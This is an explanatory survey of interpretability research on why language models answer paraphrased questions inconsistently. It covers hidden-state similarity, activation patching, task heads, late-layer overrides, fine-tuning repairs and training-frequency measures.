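| Attribute | People standing near a table with open pizza boxes | People standing near a table with closed pizza boxes | Individuals are positioned close to a table with open pizza boxes |
| Relation | A motorcycle is parked inside of a building | A motorcycle is parked outside of a building | The building contains the parked motorcycle |

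The entity triplets come from CounterFact, a collection of unfinished factual sentences. Rizwan and colleagues took 5,000 of its entries and made 25 triplets from each, choosing distractors with high word overlap. The other triplets come from SugarCrepe++, a set of 4,752 image captions in which the distractor changes or swaps objects, attributes or relations.

At each layer, they scaled every vector to length 1 and measured the distance *D* between each two members of a triplet. (For vectors of length 1, *D*² = 2 − 2cos, so a smaller distance always means a higher cosine.) The model succeeds on a triplet if the anchor and its paraphrase are the closest two:

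*D*(anchor, paraphrase) < min{*D*(anchor, distractor), *D*(paraphrase, distractor)}.

The success rate at a layer is the share of triplets that satisfy this condition. If the three distances came in random order, the rate would be one third. The test is less vulnerable to anisotropy than a single cosine, because a component shared by all three texts brings them all closer together.

Rizwan and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 from before and after they were trained to follow instructions. They also tested two *embedding models*, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B, which are trained to turn texts into vectors that reflect meaning.

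Word overlap caused failures at every depth. With averaged states, the success rate often dipped in the middle layers, then recovered and levelled off. With last-token states, it stagnated or rose slowly over the same layers. Only the later layers separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably, and many failures on the captions remained. The ordinary and instruction-tuned models had similar success rates up to about the middle layers, after which the instruction-tuned ones improved faster. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the influence of shared words arises mostly in pre-training and that later training only partly corrects it.

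Averages did better than last-token states, most clearly on CounterFact. Some of that gap may come from how the sentences end. In the first row of the table, the anchor and the distractor both end in "from", while the paraphrase ends in "to". The last-token state starts out as the vector for that final word, so the distractor's state starts out closer to the anchor's than the paraphrase's does.

The embedding models were almost perfect on CounterFact, where the distractor usually names a different person or place. On the captions, they did best when the main object changed and struggled when only an attribute or relation changed. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that training on similarity rewards whatever cue separates texts most easily, which is often a name. If the same holds for questions, two that differ only in naming Australia or Austria would be easy to tell apart, while "Did Anna pay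 Ben?" and "Did Ben pay Anna?" would be harder because only the people's roles differ.

Sentence structure may also contribute to the similarity, since the distractors tend to keep the anchor's structure while the paraphrases change it. Acevedo and colleagues measured the effect of structure with about 2,000 pairs such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush", which have the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings. They checked whether neighbouring sentences in one set had neighbouring counterparts in the other. The score is 1 if the nearest neighbours always match and 0 if the two arrangements are unrelated. It was above 0.7 at every layer when they joined the token states end to end. Structure alone therefore makes states similar in this sense, and could account for some of the failures that Rizwan and colleagues attribute to words.

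### Middle layers where wording and meaning are both hard to read

Rizwan and colleagues also trained a linear probe at each layer to identify the input token from its hidden state. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers and lowest around the middle of the network. It partly recovered in later layers and fell again near the end.

The researchers used a large collection of tests for text embeddings to check whether internal states capture meaning better as they retain less of the exact wording. On classification, retrieval and several other tasks, scores rose through the early layers, fell in the middle and recovered near the top. Reranking scores stayed flat, and clustering scores generally rose. The researchers place the dip at 40–60% of the network's depth, where failures on the triplets were also most frequent.

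It seems odd that shared words would matter most where they are hardest to identify. A possible explanation is that the layers transform similar sentences in similar ways, so two states can stay close to each other even after both have moved far from the original word vectors. The injectivity theorem also implies that a hidden state almost surely still determines its prompt, even when a linear probe can't identify the words.

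Acevedo and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In DeepSeek-V3, the similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers and high in the central ones. They saw the same overall pattern in Gemma 3 12B, which Rizwan and colleagues also tested, so the choice of model is unlikely to explain the difference. A better explanation is that Acevedo and colleagues compared paraphrases against a background of other sentences, with no distractors designed to share their words. A paraphrase can be much closer to the original than an unrelated sentence, yet farther from it than a sentence that differs in one decisive word. The harder test with distractors is therefore the relevant one for near-identical questions.

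Results about such small distances may also vary between models. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared 16 models by listing the distances between many sentences in each and correlating the lists. On ordinary web text, the average correlation between two models was about 0.53 for all pairs of sentences but only about 0.10 for just the closest neighbours. This drop may be partly because distances among close neighbours vary little, so small disturbances can reorder them. Still, two models can both group geography questions together but differ in which of those questions are closest to each other.

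Wu and Khosla also compared the models on groups of 50 sentences that had the same meaning but different wording. The average correlation within these groups was 0.50, about the same as across the sentences from which they had built the groups (0.48). Since meaning hardly varied within a group, the correlation must largely reflect similar responses to differences in wording. The models' states seem to record style in partly similar ways, which is one reason paraphrases don't all produce the same state.

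### Subtracting the states of a minimal pair

Subtracting one state from the other also removes the shared component. In the example above, (10, 1, 0) − (10, 0, 1) = (0, 1, −1). The result is a *difference vector*, which shows how the edit changed the state. Researchers can then check whether the same kind of edit moves states in the same direction in different sentences.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models*, compared the internal states of 104 models on 150,000 minimal pairs in English, Chinese and Russian. Each pair consists of a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one, such as "Anne hasn't respected herself" and "Anne hasn't respected itself", rather than two phrasings of a question. For each pair, they subtracted one sentence's internal state from the other's at five layers, using a token near the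 end of the sentence. They then computed the cosine between the resulting difference vectors of different pairs.

Pairs that tested the same narrow point of grammar had much more similar difference vectors than pairs that tested different points. The gap roughly halved each time Zhou and colleagues moved to a broader grammatical category. The pairs with similar vectors were also partly the same across models. For each English pair, the researchers found the 1% of other pairs with the most similar difference vectors. Two models shared 47.1% of these neighbours on average, compared with about 1% expected by chance. The figure was 41.4% for Chinese and 13.9% for Russian. The researchers attribute these differences to how much of each language was in the models' training data.

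Similar edits in different languages had little in common. When the English and Chinese pairs both tested whether a word like "herself" agrees with the noun it refers to, the average cosine was 0.049. This is close to zero, though higher than when the pairs tested different points of grammar.

The subtraction does not cancel the swapped words, although Zhou and colleagues assume that it cancels everything except the grammatical point. "Dana hasn't respected herself" and "Dana hasn't respected itself" give a difference vector much like the one from the Anne pair, but both pairs replace "herself" with "itself", so the similarity could come from the words, the rule or both. The researchers note that pairs with similar difference vectors often share vocabulary. Isolating the rule would require pairs that break it with different words.

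The cosine between two difference vectors also ignores their lengths, so an edit that barely moves the state can score as high as one that moves it a long way. For questions, a useful control would measure how far a harmless rewording moves the state. If replacing "Australia" with "Austria" moved it no farther than replacing "What is" with "What's", the size of the shift would not show that the model treats the country as more important than the contraction. The direction of the shift might still determine the model's answer.

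### Linear maps and different wordings of a query

The methods so far compare states without saying which part of a state matters for the answer. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, start from the answers instead and define when two queries are paraphrases for a particular model. Take a text *s* followed by one of two queries. Query *q*₁ is "Is the text written in English?", with the answers "yes" and "no". Query *q*₂ tells the model to reply "A" if the text is in English and "B" if it isn't. The queries are paraphrases for the model if, for every text *s*,

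log [P(yes | *s*, *q*₁) / P(no | *s*, *q*₁)] = β × log [P(A | *s*, *q*₂) / P(B | *s*, *q*₂)],

where β is a fixed number other than zero. If β is 1, the odds are always equal. If β is 2, a text that gets odds of 9 to 1 for "yes" gets odds of 3 to 1 for "A", so the model leans the same way but less strongly.

This definition describes how a model behaves, so it may not reflect what the queries mean. If a model gives two queries the same probabilities for every text, they are paraphrases for that model even if their correct answers differ. The definition also lets a researcher match the answers in any way, so "Is the shop open?" and "Is the shop closed?" could qualify, with "yes" to one matched to "no" to the other.

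The definition has a geometric consequence. A model computes the log odds of "yes" against "no" by multiplying its top-layer last-token state *f* by the difference between two output vectors:

log [P(yes) / P(no)] = (*g*(yes) − *g*(no)) · *f*,

where *g*(yes) and *g*(no) are the vectors the model uses to score those tokens. Only the part of *f* that lies along *g*(yes) − *g*(no) affects these odds. Marconato and colleagues prove that if two queries are paraphrases in their sense, and the states vary enough to cover the relevant directions, then one invertible linear map connects the relevant parts of the two states for every text. With two possible answers, the relevant part is a single number. In a state with 4,096 dimensions, the theorem therefore constrains one dimension and says nothing about the other 4,095.

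Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, tested a related idea in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They gave a model a sentence on its own and recorded its hidden state. They then gave it the sentence with a query, such as whether the sentence is true, and recorded the probabilities of the possible answers. Finally, they trained a linear probe to predict those probabilities from the state of the sentence alone:

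P(*y* | *s*, *q*) ≈ exp(*w*_y · *f*(*s*) + *b*_y) / Σ exp(*w*_y′ · *f*(*s*) + *b*_y′),

where the weights *w* and offsets *b* depend on the query and the sum runs over the possible answers. If the probe succeeds, the information that the model needs for its answer is already present in a simple form before it sees the query.

The researchers varied the wording by writing the query about a sentence's language in English, Italian, Spanish and Chinese, and the query about truth with three sets of answer labels. The table shows how well the probe predicted the model's own top answer at the middle layer on sentences it was not trained on. Scores are F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

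| Query | Wording | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which language is the sentence in? | English | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| | Italian | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| | Spanish | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| | Chinese | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Is the sentence true? | True / False | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| | Valid / Invalid | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| | Yes / No | 0.93 | 0.92 |

When the researchers shuffled the states so that they no longer matched the sentences, the Llama probe scored only 0.05 on language and 0.49 on truth. Rewording the query therefore made little difference to how well the probe worked for Llama. In Gemma, the labels of the truth query hardly mattered at the middle layer but mattered more in earlier layers. The Gemma probe's low scores on language are harder to interpret because the model itself was often wrong about the language, scoring only 0.59 with the English query, so the probe had to predict erratic answers.

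Valer and colleagues trained a new probe for each wording, so these results do not show that one linear map serves them all. The probe's input never includes the query, so all three versions of the truth query use the same sentence states and differ only in the answers that the probe must predict. The experiment shows that a linear probe can predict the answers to each wording, but it doesn't compare the states that the different wordings produce. A stronger test for a shared map would train the probe on "True" and "False", match those labels to "Yes" and "No", and apply it to the reworded query without further training.

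### Similar states can give different answers

The formula for the log odds shows why similarity between states is an unreliable guide to a model's answers. If *g*(yes) − *g*(no) is (0, 1, −1), the state (10, 1, 0) has log odds of 1, so "yes" gets 73% of the probability shared by the two answers. The state (10, 0, 1) has log odds of −1, so "yes" gets 27%. The model therefore answers "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, although the cosine between the states is 0.99. The state (−10, 1, 0) also gives "yes" 73%, although its cosine with (10, 1, 0) is −0.98.

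Paraphrases can have very different states even when the model interprets both correctly. If one wording asks for "yes" or "no" and another for "A" or "B", the last-token states at the top layer have to differ because the model must predict different tokens. Differences in tone, language or expected length can have the same effect.

Texts with different meanings can also have very similar hidden states. BERTScore measures how well a summary matches a reference text by comparing their hidden states. Rizwan and colleagues tested it on correct summaries and misleading texts that reused much of the wording. In 64% of cases, the misleading text scored at least as high as the correct summary.

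Similarity still has some bearing on what models do. The same researchers edited single facts in a model and checked its answers to prompts about other facts. Unwanted changes were more likely when the wording was similar, but they were also common without it. The most probable next token changed for 56.6% of the prompts worded like the edited one and for 49.3% of the others.

The internal states for two wordings of a question can partly match even when the model answers them differently. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tested Llama 3.2 3B on five wordings of an instruction to count repeated tokens. The correct answer was 10. The original wording produced 14, two others produced 8, and the remaining two produced 10. When the researchers converted the state entering one of the last layers into the number it most favoured, they got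 10 for both the original wording and a "how many" version. The model still answered 14 to the original and 10 to the "how many" version.

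## Which internal differences change the answer

Two wordings of a question almost always produce different internal states, but many of those differences have no effect on the answer. Researchers find the differences that matter by altering part of a state while the model processes a prompt and checking whether the answer changes.

Suppose a model answers "Canberra" to "What is the capital of Australia?" but "Sydney" to a rewording. The model may have encoded the reworded question differently, so later layers process a different version of the question. It may have encoded the question well enough but activated the task of naming a capital too weakly, so another association, such as Australia's largest city, determines the answer. Or it may have reached "Canberra" in its middle layers before a later component overrode it. These faults need different fixes, and one error can involve more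 than one of them.

### Activation patching in three runs

*Activation patching* means copying a hidden state, or the output of one component, from one run of a model into another. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a browser tool that lets non-experts try the method, explains it with two prompts. The model continues the source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", with "Paris" and the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", with "Rome".

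1. The model processes the source prompt, and the researcher stores its hidden states.
2. The model processes the target prompt, which shows its normal answer.
3. The model processes the target prompt again, but at one layer and one token the researcher replaces the hidden state with the stored one. The remaining layers then run as usual.

In one demonstration, the researchers copied the layer-20 state at "Tower" into a prompt about the Colosseum, and the model answered "Paris".

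A positive result like this means that the copied state was sufficient, in that prompt, to produce the source's answer. Other states might be sufficient too, and the difference between the prompts may have arisen elsewhere. In the extreme case, copying the top layer's last-token state always produces "Paris", whatever happened in the layers below, because that state determines the first token of the answer. A patch is more informative when it works at an early layer or copies only a small component.

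If the answer stays the same, Lincroft and colleagues conclude that the relevant information was elsewhere. This conclusion is often right, but the copied state may contain the information and have too little influence because the unpatched tokens still lead the model toward Rome. A null result for one state is therefore weak evidence, so researchers usually repeat the experiment over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

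To patch between two wordings of a question, a researcher can use the wording that got the right answer as the source and the one that got a wrong answer as the target. But the wordings often differ in length, so their tokens don't line up. Some studies avoid this problem by patching only at the last token, but this misses differences at earlier tokens.

### When the model encodes the question differently

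Changes in spacing and capital letters are a simple test of encoding because they leave the words of the question unchanged. Kang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *When Format Changes Meaning*, wrote each question in eight formats, using the label "Question" or "QUESTION", with or without a space before the label and after the colon. A model counted as inconsistent on a question if its eight answers were not all the same. On a test of common sense, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was inconsistent on 10% of questions and GPT-4o on 7%. When the prompt also included four worked examples, the rate rose to 51% for Llama and fell to 4% for GPT-4o.

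Three people answered a set of true/false questions in all eight formats. Two were almost perfectly consistent. The third answered 16% of questions inconsistently when the format changed and 24% when it stayed the same, so the format probably didn't cause the inconsistency.

In Llama, the last-token states at the top layer formed separate clusters for the eight formats, and a probe identified the format with over 99% accuracy. The farther apart the states for two formats were, the less often the model gave the same answer under both. The rank correlation between distance and agreement ranged from −0.31 to −0.64 across tasks at the layer where it was strongest, which was usually in the middle of the network.

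Kang and colleagues did not patch any states, so they can't show that the distance between states caused the disagreement. Changing more elements of the format both moved the states farther apart and made the answers less consistent, but the two effects might be separate. The outcome also depends on how close the model was to a tie between answers before the edit. A small shift can change an uncertain answer without changing a confident one, and the researchers found that Llama was more consistent when it was more confident.

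Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *StateSwap*, went further and exchanged hidden states between two framings of the same multiple-choice question. The model has to list the correct option in one framing and the incorrect options in the other, so these are not strict paraphrases, but a model that can identify the correct option should succeed at both. The researchers added a new token that was not in the model's training data to the end of every prompt, and padded the instructions so that it always had the same position. The token has no learned meaning, but its hidden state picks up information from the prompt.

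In Qwen 2.5 7B, the added token's states were mixed in the early layers, clearly separated by framing in the middle layers, and less separated near the top. The researchers then swapped these states between the framings without changing the text, over layers 11–20 in Qwen and layers 21–40 in a second model, GLM-4 9B. Accuracy rose by 0.9 to 4.4 percentage points on selected MMLU subjects and a Chinese medical exam.

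Agreement between the framings also rose, most for GLM-4 on MMLU. Of the questions it answered correctly under at least one framing, the share it answered correctly under both rose from 73.0% before the swap to 78.2% after. This corresponds to a rise in paired accuracy from about 57% to about 62%.

The swap helped in both directions, which is odd. If one framing simply produced a better state, copying that state into the other framing should help and the reverse swap should hurt. Perhaps each patched run benefits from both framings because it combines the text of one with a state the model formed under the other.

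The content of the swapped state seems to matter, since replacing it with zeros or random numbers disrupted the replies far more than the swap did. But the effect also depended on the added token. When Gao and colleagues swapped the states of the last ordinary token instead, the replies hardly changed. When they moved the added token to an earlier position, over 95% of the patched replies were incoherent or failed to answer the question. These results are good evidence that a framing creates an internal difference that can change the answer, but weaker evidence that this difference causes the inconsistency users see, because ordinary prompts don't contain the added token.

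### When the right task is activated too weakly

The best evidence for weak task activation comes from a study of much simpler questions, *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used 17 tasks with very short answers, such as naming a country's capital or the opposite of a word. They presented each task either as an instruction, worded in several ways ("The capital city of Japan is"), or as a series of examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at giving the opposites of the same set of words differed by up to a factor of four between prompts.

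They looked for an explanation in the model's *attention heads*, the attention calculations that run side by side in each layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 of them. To see what a head contributes at the last token, they used the *logit lens*, which takes the model's final step, where every token in the vocabulary is scored, and applies it directly to output from an earlier layer. The result is a ranked list of the tokens that the head's output favours.

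For the prompt about Japan's capital, one head in layer 16 favoured "cities", "towns" and the Chinese word for "city". These words describe the task rather than answer the question, so the researchers call such heads *lexical task heads*. The same head favoured "companies" when the task was to name a product's maker.

To identify these heads systematically, they wrote a list of descriptive words for each task. A head qualifies on a prompt if at least one of its top 10 tokens is on the list. It qualifies for a prompt style (instructions or examples) if it qualifies on at least 10% of the prompts in that style. Both thresholds are lenient and the word lists are a matter of judgement, but lists written by three other language models picked out similar heads.

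Among prompts that the model answered correctly, an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same for instructions and examples. Earlier research had found that the two styles mostly rely on different heads, but it studied the heads that produce *function vectors*, outputs that trigger a task without necessarily translating into words that describe it. Those heads are largely different from the lexical task heads, so both findings can be true. Two paraphrases usually differ much less than an instruction and a list of examples do, so they may well share more than 73% of their lexical task heads.

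Yang and colleagues then used patching to test whether the heads affect the answer. They took the bare prompt "Japan:", which doesn't say what the model should do. For each head, they averaged the output over many prompts about capitals, so that particular answers such as "Tokyo" would largely cancel out. They scaled this average and inserted it into the run on the bare prompt. This recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. Averages from examples and from each of the instructions worked about equally well. Averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect.

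When the model got a prompt wrong, fewer heads qualified as lexical task heads, and their outputs were smaller on average. Adding examples to a prompt increased both measures, and accuracy rose with them in 14 of the 17 tasks. A second group, the *retrieval heads*, promotes the answer itself, such as "Tokyo". Strengthening the lexical task heads made more retrieval heads promote the right answer, and made them do so more strongly.

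They conclude that the wording of a prompt affects the strength of the task signal, which steers what the model retrieves. One of their examples is the Bluesmobile, a Dodge from the film *The Blues Brothers*. A model may be able to retrieve "Dodge" as the maker, but if the signal for naming a maker is weak, it may give the film's title instead.

To test this explanation, Yang and colleagues took prompts that the model had answered wrongly and replaced the outputs of the lexical task heads with scaled-up averages from successful prompts. This repaired some of the prompts but not all. The repair fits their explanation but doesn't prove that weak activation caused those errors. A strong enough boost can also override a prompt that the model handles well, so it might fix errors that have a different cause. On programming problems, for example, when they moderately boosted the heads for "Python",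 the model switched to Python in 90% of cases, even though the prompt contained the beginning of a JavaScript function. When they boosted the heads too much, the model just repeated the word "Python".

A signal can also be too weak because the prompt activates a competing task. In "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the intended task is to name the maker, but North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and the country it comes from. The model answered "America", a country instead of a maker. Ambiguous prompts activated fewer heads for naming makers than prompts with clear examples, such as "Gmail: Google", and activated the heads for naming countries more strongly.

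The effect was even stronger with lists of numbers. If the examples are [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4, the rule must be to choose the even number, which the model did 94% of the time. Reversing the second list to [4, 3] leaves two possible rules, choosing the even number or choosing the first one. Accuracy on the same test lists then fell to 0%, but this counts only the even number as correct, even though choosing the first number fits the examples equally well. Prompts that support different rules aren't paraphrases, so a change of answer between them isn't over-separation.

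### When a later component overrides the answer

The main evidence for an override comes from *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*. In that study, Llama 3.2 3B counted ten repetitions of "apple" as 14, and the 1B version answered 8. Yet a linear probe could read the correct count from the last-token state almost perfectly at nearly every layer.

The study traces the error to the *MLP* (multilayer perceptron), the part of a layer that processes each token's state separately after attention has brought in information from other tokens. In the 3B model, the logit lens gives 10 as the favoured number when the state enters layer 26, near the end of the network. The number is still 10 after that layer's attention step but changes to 14 after its MLP.

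Removing the MLP's contribution changes the answer but doesn't reliably correct it. Replacing the output of the layer-26 MLP with its average over lists of different words changed the model's answer for ten apples from 14 to 11. For eleven apples the answer changed to 11, which is correct, and for twelve it changed to 13. In the 1B model, setting the output of the responsible MLP to zero left the answer for ten apples at 8 and didn't produce the correct count for any list length tested.

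The model also may not have had a correct count to override, despite the probe's result. In the probe's training prompts, more apples always meant a longer prompt, so the probe may have learned to detect length instead of count. The logit lens gives 10 at the entrance to layer 26 for lists of ten, eleven and twelve apples, so it may be correct for ten only by coincidence.

In the comparison of five wordings, the original question and the "how many" version both enter layer 26 with 10 as the favoured number but get different answers. The other three wordings all enter and leave the layer with 8 as the favoured number, yet the model answers one of them correctly. The favoured number is evidently only part of what the state contains. The MLP also pushed towards 14 under the "how many" wording, but not enough to change the answer. It raised the log odds of 14 against 10 by 1.06, compared with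 1.75 for the original question.

The layout of the list had a larger effect. When commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the apples, the same MLP pushed the 3B model towards the correct answer, and the model counted correctly. An earlier difference in encoding therefore seems to determine whether the override happens. An engineer could try to fix such an error by changing either the encoding or the MLP.

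### When a patch works far from the source of the error

Patching a layer can restore an answer even if nothing went wrong at that layer. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, asked four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters to rate their agreement with 239 policy statements from 1 to 7. One statement was that event organisers should be able to request a vaccination certificate at the entrance. They rewrote each statement in up to six ways. Two rewrites reversed the meaning by adding "not" or using an opposite such as "unable". The other four, meant to preserve the meaning, made the sentence passive, replaced "request" with "make a request for", or highlighted one part of the sentence, as in "It is the vaccination certificate that...".

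The researchers counted a flip when a model took a clear side on both versions and the two answers were inconsistent. The highest flip rate for any rewrite was 27.0% in Gemma 3 4B and 14.3% in Qwen3 14B. Rewrites that reversed the meaning caused the most flips, so under-separation was the more common error. Rewrites that preserved the meaning moved Gemma 3 4B's average rating by 0.6 to 1.2 points, more than the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt. Some of this movement may be reasonable, because "It is the vaccination certificate that..." can suggest that organisers should be able to request only that certificate.

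To trace these changes, they copied states from the run on the original statement into the run on the rewritten one, always at the last token. They measured the effect on the probabilities of all seven ratings with a restoration score:

R = 1 − *d*(patched, original) / *d*(rewritten, original).

Here *d* is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move along the scale and how far. R is 1 if the patch fully restores the original probabilities, 0 if it makes no difference, and negative if it makes the gap larger.

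Copying a layer's full output worked best, and worked from the middle layers onward. Copying only the attention output or only the MLP output was much less effective. This is largely to be expected, because the last token has to collect information about the statement from earlier tokens, and once it has, its state carries nearly everything the answer depends on. The experiment therefore shows roughly when the effect of the wording reaches the last token. It doesn't show whether the model encoded the statement differently, activated the task too weakly or overrode a correct state. Huang and colleagues say they found where a patch is sufficient, not where the difference originates.

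For the rewrites that reversed the meaning, they patched only the pairs in which the model had correctly changed its answer. Patching restored the original answer at about the same layers for these correct changes as for the unwanted ones. Both kinds of change seem to affect the answer through the same pathway, so it may be hard to block the unwanted effects of wording at these layers without also blocking the effect of a word like "not".

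A medical study gives more direct evidence that the place to repair an error can differ from the place where researchers detect it. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) examines MedGemma-4B, which answers questions about medical images. The researchers built FlipBank, a collection of 158 pairs of questions about chest X-rays. The model gives opposite yes-or-no answers to the questions in each pair, although a separate language model gives the two a similarity score above 0.95. As the previous section explained, such scores can be high even when meanings differ, so some of the pairs may not be true paraphrases.

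One pair clearly is. For the same image, "Is there pleural effusion?" gave log odds of 8.75 in favour of "yes", while "Is pleural fluid present?" gave −0.625, a slight preference for "no". To find the cause, the researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that breaks a hidden state down into a limited number of active features. At layer 17, a feature numbered 3818 was at 0 for the first question and 268 for the second. When they removed this difference from the second run, the log odds rose from −0.625 to 2.0 and the answer became "yes". The patch thus recovered

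(2.0 + 0.625) / (8.75 + 0.625) = 28%

of the gap, compared with an average of 8% for ten randomly chosen features.

This result supports the idea that the model encoded the two questions differently, but it comes from a single case and leaves 72% of the gap unexplained. The feature's meaning is also unclear. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that it separates questions about the presence of a finding from questions about ruling it out. In tests on one image, it was strongly active for questions about presence and at zero for questions about ruling out. But it was also at zero for "Is there pleural effusion?", which is about presence. It also went from 0 for "Is there evidence of mass?" to 140 for "Can you see a tumor?", although the model gave the same answer to both.

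The researchers then tried to reduce the inconsistency through training. They left the model's parameters unchanged and trained small additional matrices in layers 15 to 19, around the layer where they had found the feature. When they rewarded only agreement between paraphrases, the model learned to answer "yes" to everything, so it no longer distinguished questions that should get different answers. After they also rewarded correct answers, the flip rate on a separate set of 158 test questions fell from 14.6% to 4.4%. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On X-rays from another collection, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8%.

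Training other layers worked even better. The table shows the average gap in log odds between paraphrases on a validation set. The untrained model's gap was 1.87.

| Layers trained | Average gap | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 0.26 | 86% |
| 15–19 | 0.38 | 80% |
| 25–33 | 0.70 | 63% |

Training the early layers may work best because it can prevent the difference from developing. That would fit an encoding error but doesn't prove one, since changing the early layers also affects everything computed after them.

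Kang and colleagues had less success with training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on questions in all eight formats, then tested it on the same questions in formats it had not seen. Accuracy rose from 76% to 92%, but inconsistency also rose slightly, from 18% to 21%. Training a model on several versions of a question doesn't necessarily teach it to ignore differences between versions in general.

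### How far the results extend

Researchers can patch a model only if they can access its internal states, so most of this work uses small models with public parameters. The table lists the largest model in which each study reports directly altering internal states or outputs, excluding changes made by training.

| Study | Largest model altered | Task | Where the evidence places the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
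| Kang and colleagues | none | questions in eight formats | different encoding (correlations only) |
| Gao and colleagues | 9 billion parameters | exam questions in two framings | different encoding |
| Sadanandan and Behzadan | 4 billion | yes/no questions about X-rays | different encoding (one patched case) |
| Yang and colleagues | 30 billion | 17 short-answer tasks | weak task activation |
| *Repeated-Token Counting* | 3 billion | counting repeated words | later override |
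| Huang and colleagues | 14 billion | rating policy statements | not determined |

These experiments show that certain internal differences can change an answer, but not how often each of the three kinds of fault occurs. Measuring that would require testing the same large set of paraphrases for all three.

Some of the mechanisms are more likely than others to exist in larger models. Yang and colleagues found lexical task heads in every model family they tested, including in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The counting error seems less widespread. Qwen 2.5 1.5B makes a similar mistake, but the 3B and 7B versions count ten repeated words correctly, and the logit lens shows no wrong number replacing the correct one in their late layers.

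The choice of tasks also limits the conclusions. The search for lexical task heads relies on tasks that one word can describe, such as "capital" or "opposite". A question about who is liable under a contract has no such label, and its answer may depend on several tasks at once. When Yang and colleagues combined two tasks, such as finding the capital of the country where a park is located, patching recovered only 12% to 50% of performance.

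Most of these experiments also examine answers the model gives immediately. Many current systems write out their reasoning first, so the wording of a question can affect the answer through hundreds of intermediate tokens, any of which might correct an early error or add a new one. Reasoning does not always make answers more consistent. When Kang and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to think step by step on the common-sense test, the share of questions with inconsistent answers rose from 10% to 25%. For GPT-4o, it rose only from 7% to 8%.

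## What makes a phrasing frequent, and whether common wording gets better answers

One wording of a question may activate the right task more strongly than another because the model saw that wording more often in training. Several studies since 2022 have tested versions of this idea. Frequency has large effects, but the best evidence concerns how common a question's subject or answer is. There is weaker and partly contradictory evidence that a common wording gets a better answer than a rare one with the same meaning.

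### What can be frequent

*Training frequency* is how often something occurs in the training text. A single question has several training frequencies, depending on what a researcher counts.

| What is frequent | What researchers count | In "What is the capital of Australia?" | Does rewording change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | one word, in any context | "capital" | yes |
| Exact word sequence | the same words in the same order | the whole question | yes |
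| Sentence pattern | a sequence of parts of speech | pronoun, verb, article, noun, preposition, name | usually |
| Fact | terms that occur near each other | "Australia" near "Canberra" | no |
| Task | examples of people doing the task | naming a country's capital | no |

Replacing the name in a question keeps the sentence pattern but changes the fact being asked for, which is roughly the reverse of rewording. "When was Jacques Hanegraaf born?" follows a very common pattern, but few web pages mention Hanegraaf, a Dutch former cyclist. If a model gets his birthday wrong and a film star's right, the frequency of the facts may explain the difference. The frequency of the sentence pattern can't, because both questions use the same one.

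### Counting occurrences in training text

Counting single words takes one pass through the text. Long sequences are harder because there are too many of them to tabulate in advance. Infini-gram, a search tool for open training corpora, uses a *suffix array*, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. This puts all occurrences of "What is the capital of" next to each other. The tool finds the first and last by repeatedly halving the list, then calculates the count from their positions. With a trillion tokens, each search needs only about 40 halvings. The WIMBD ("What's In My Big Data?") toolkit counts and searches whole corpora, and can also find their most common sequences and duplicate documents.

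To count sentence patterns, researchers first run a program that labels each word's part of speech. To count facts, they need a rule for how close the terms must be. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) required terms to occur within five words of each other. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) counted names that occur anywhere in the same training sequence of 2,048 tokens. Both rules can count text that doesn't state the fact. For example, "Sydney is larger than Canberra, Australia's capital" would count towards a link between Australia and Sydney. Tasks are the hardest to count, because people describe and perform the same task in many ways.

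Many developers do not publish their training data, so researchers studying their models either count words in a public collection of text and assume that the private data are similar, or use perplexity.

### Perplexity as a stand-in for frequency

*Perplexity* measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of *n* tokens, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/*n*) × [log P(*x*₁) + log P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + … + log P(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)]).

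If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the average of their logarithms is log(1/4), so the perplexity is 4. This is the same uncertainty as in a choice among four equally likely tokens.

Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, chose perplexity after trying to count exact matches in the training data of OPT, a family of models from Meta. Only nine of their 108 wordings of a prompt for sorting news articles by topic occurred there. The other 99 all had a count of zero, but perplexity can still show which of them are more familiar to a model, because its probabilities also reflect similar phrases in its training data.

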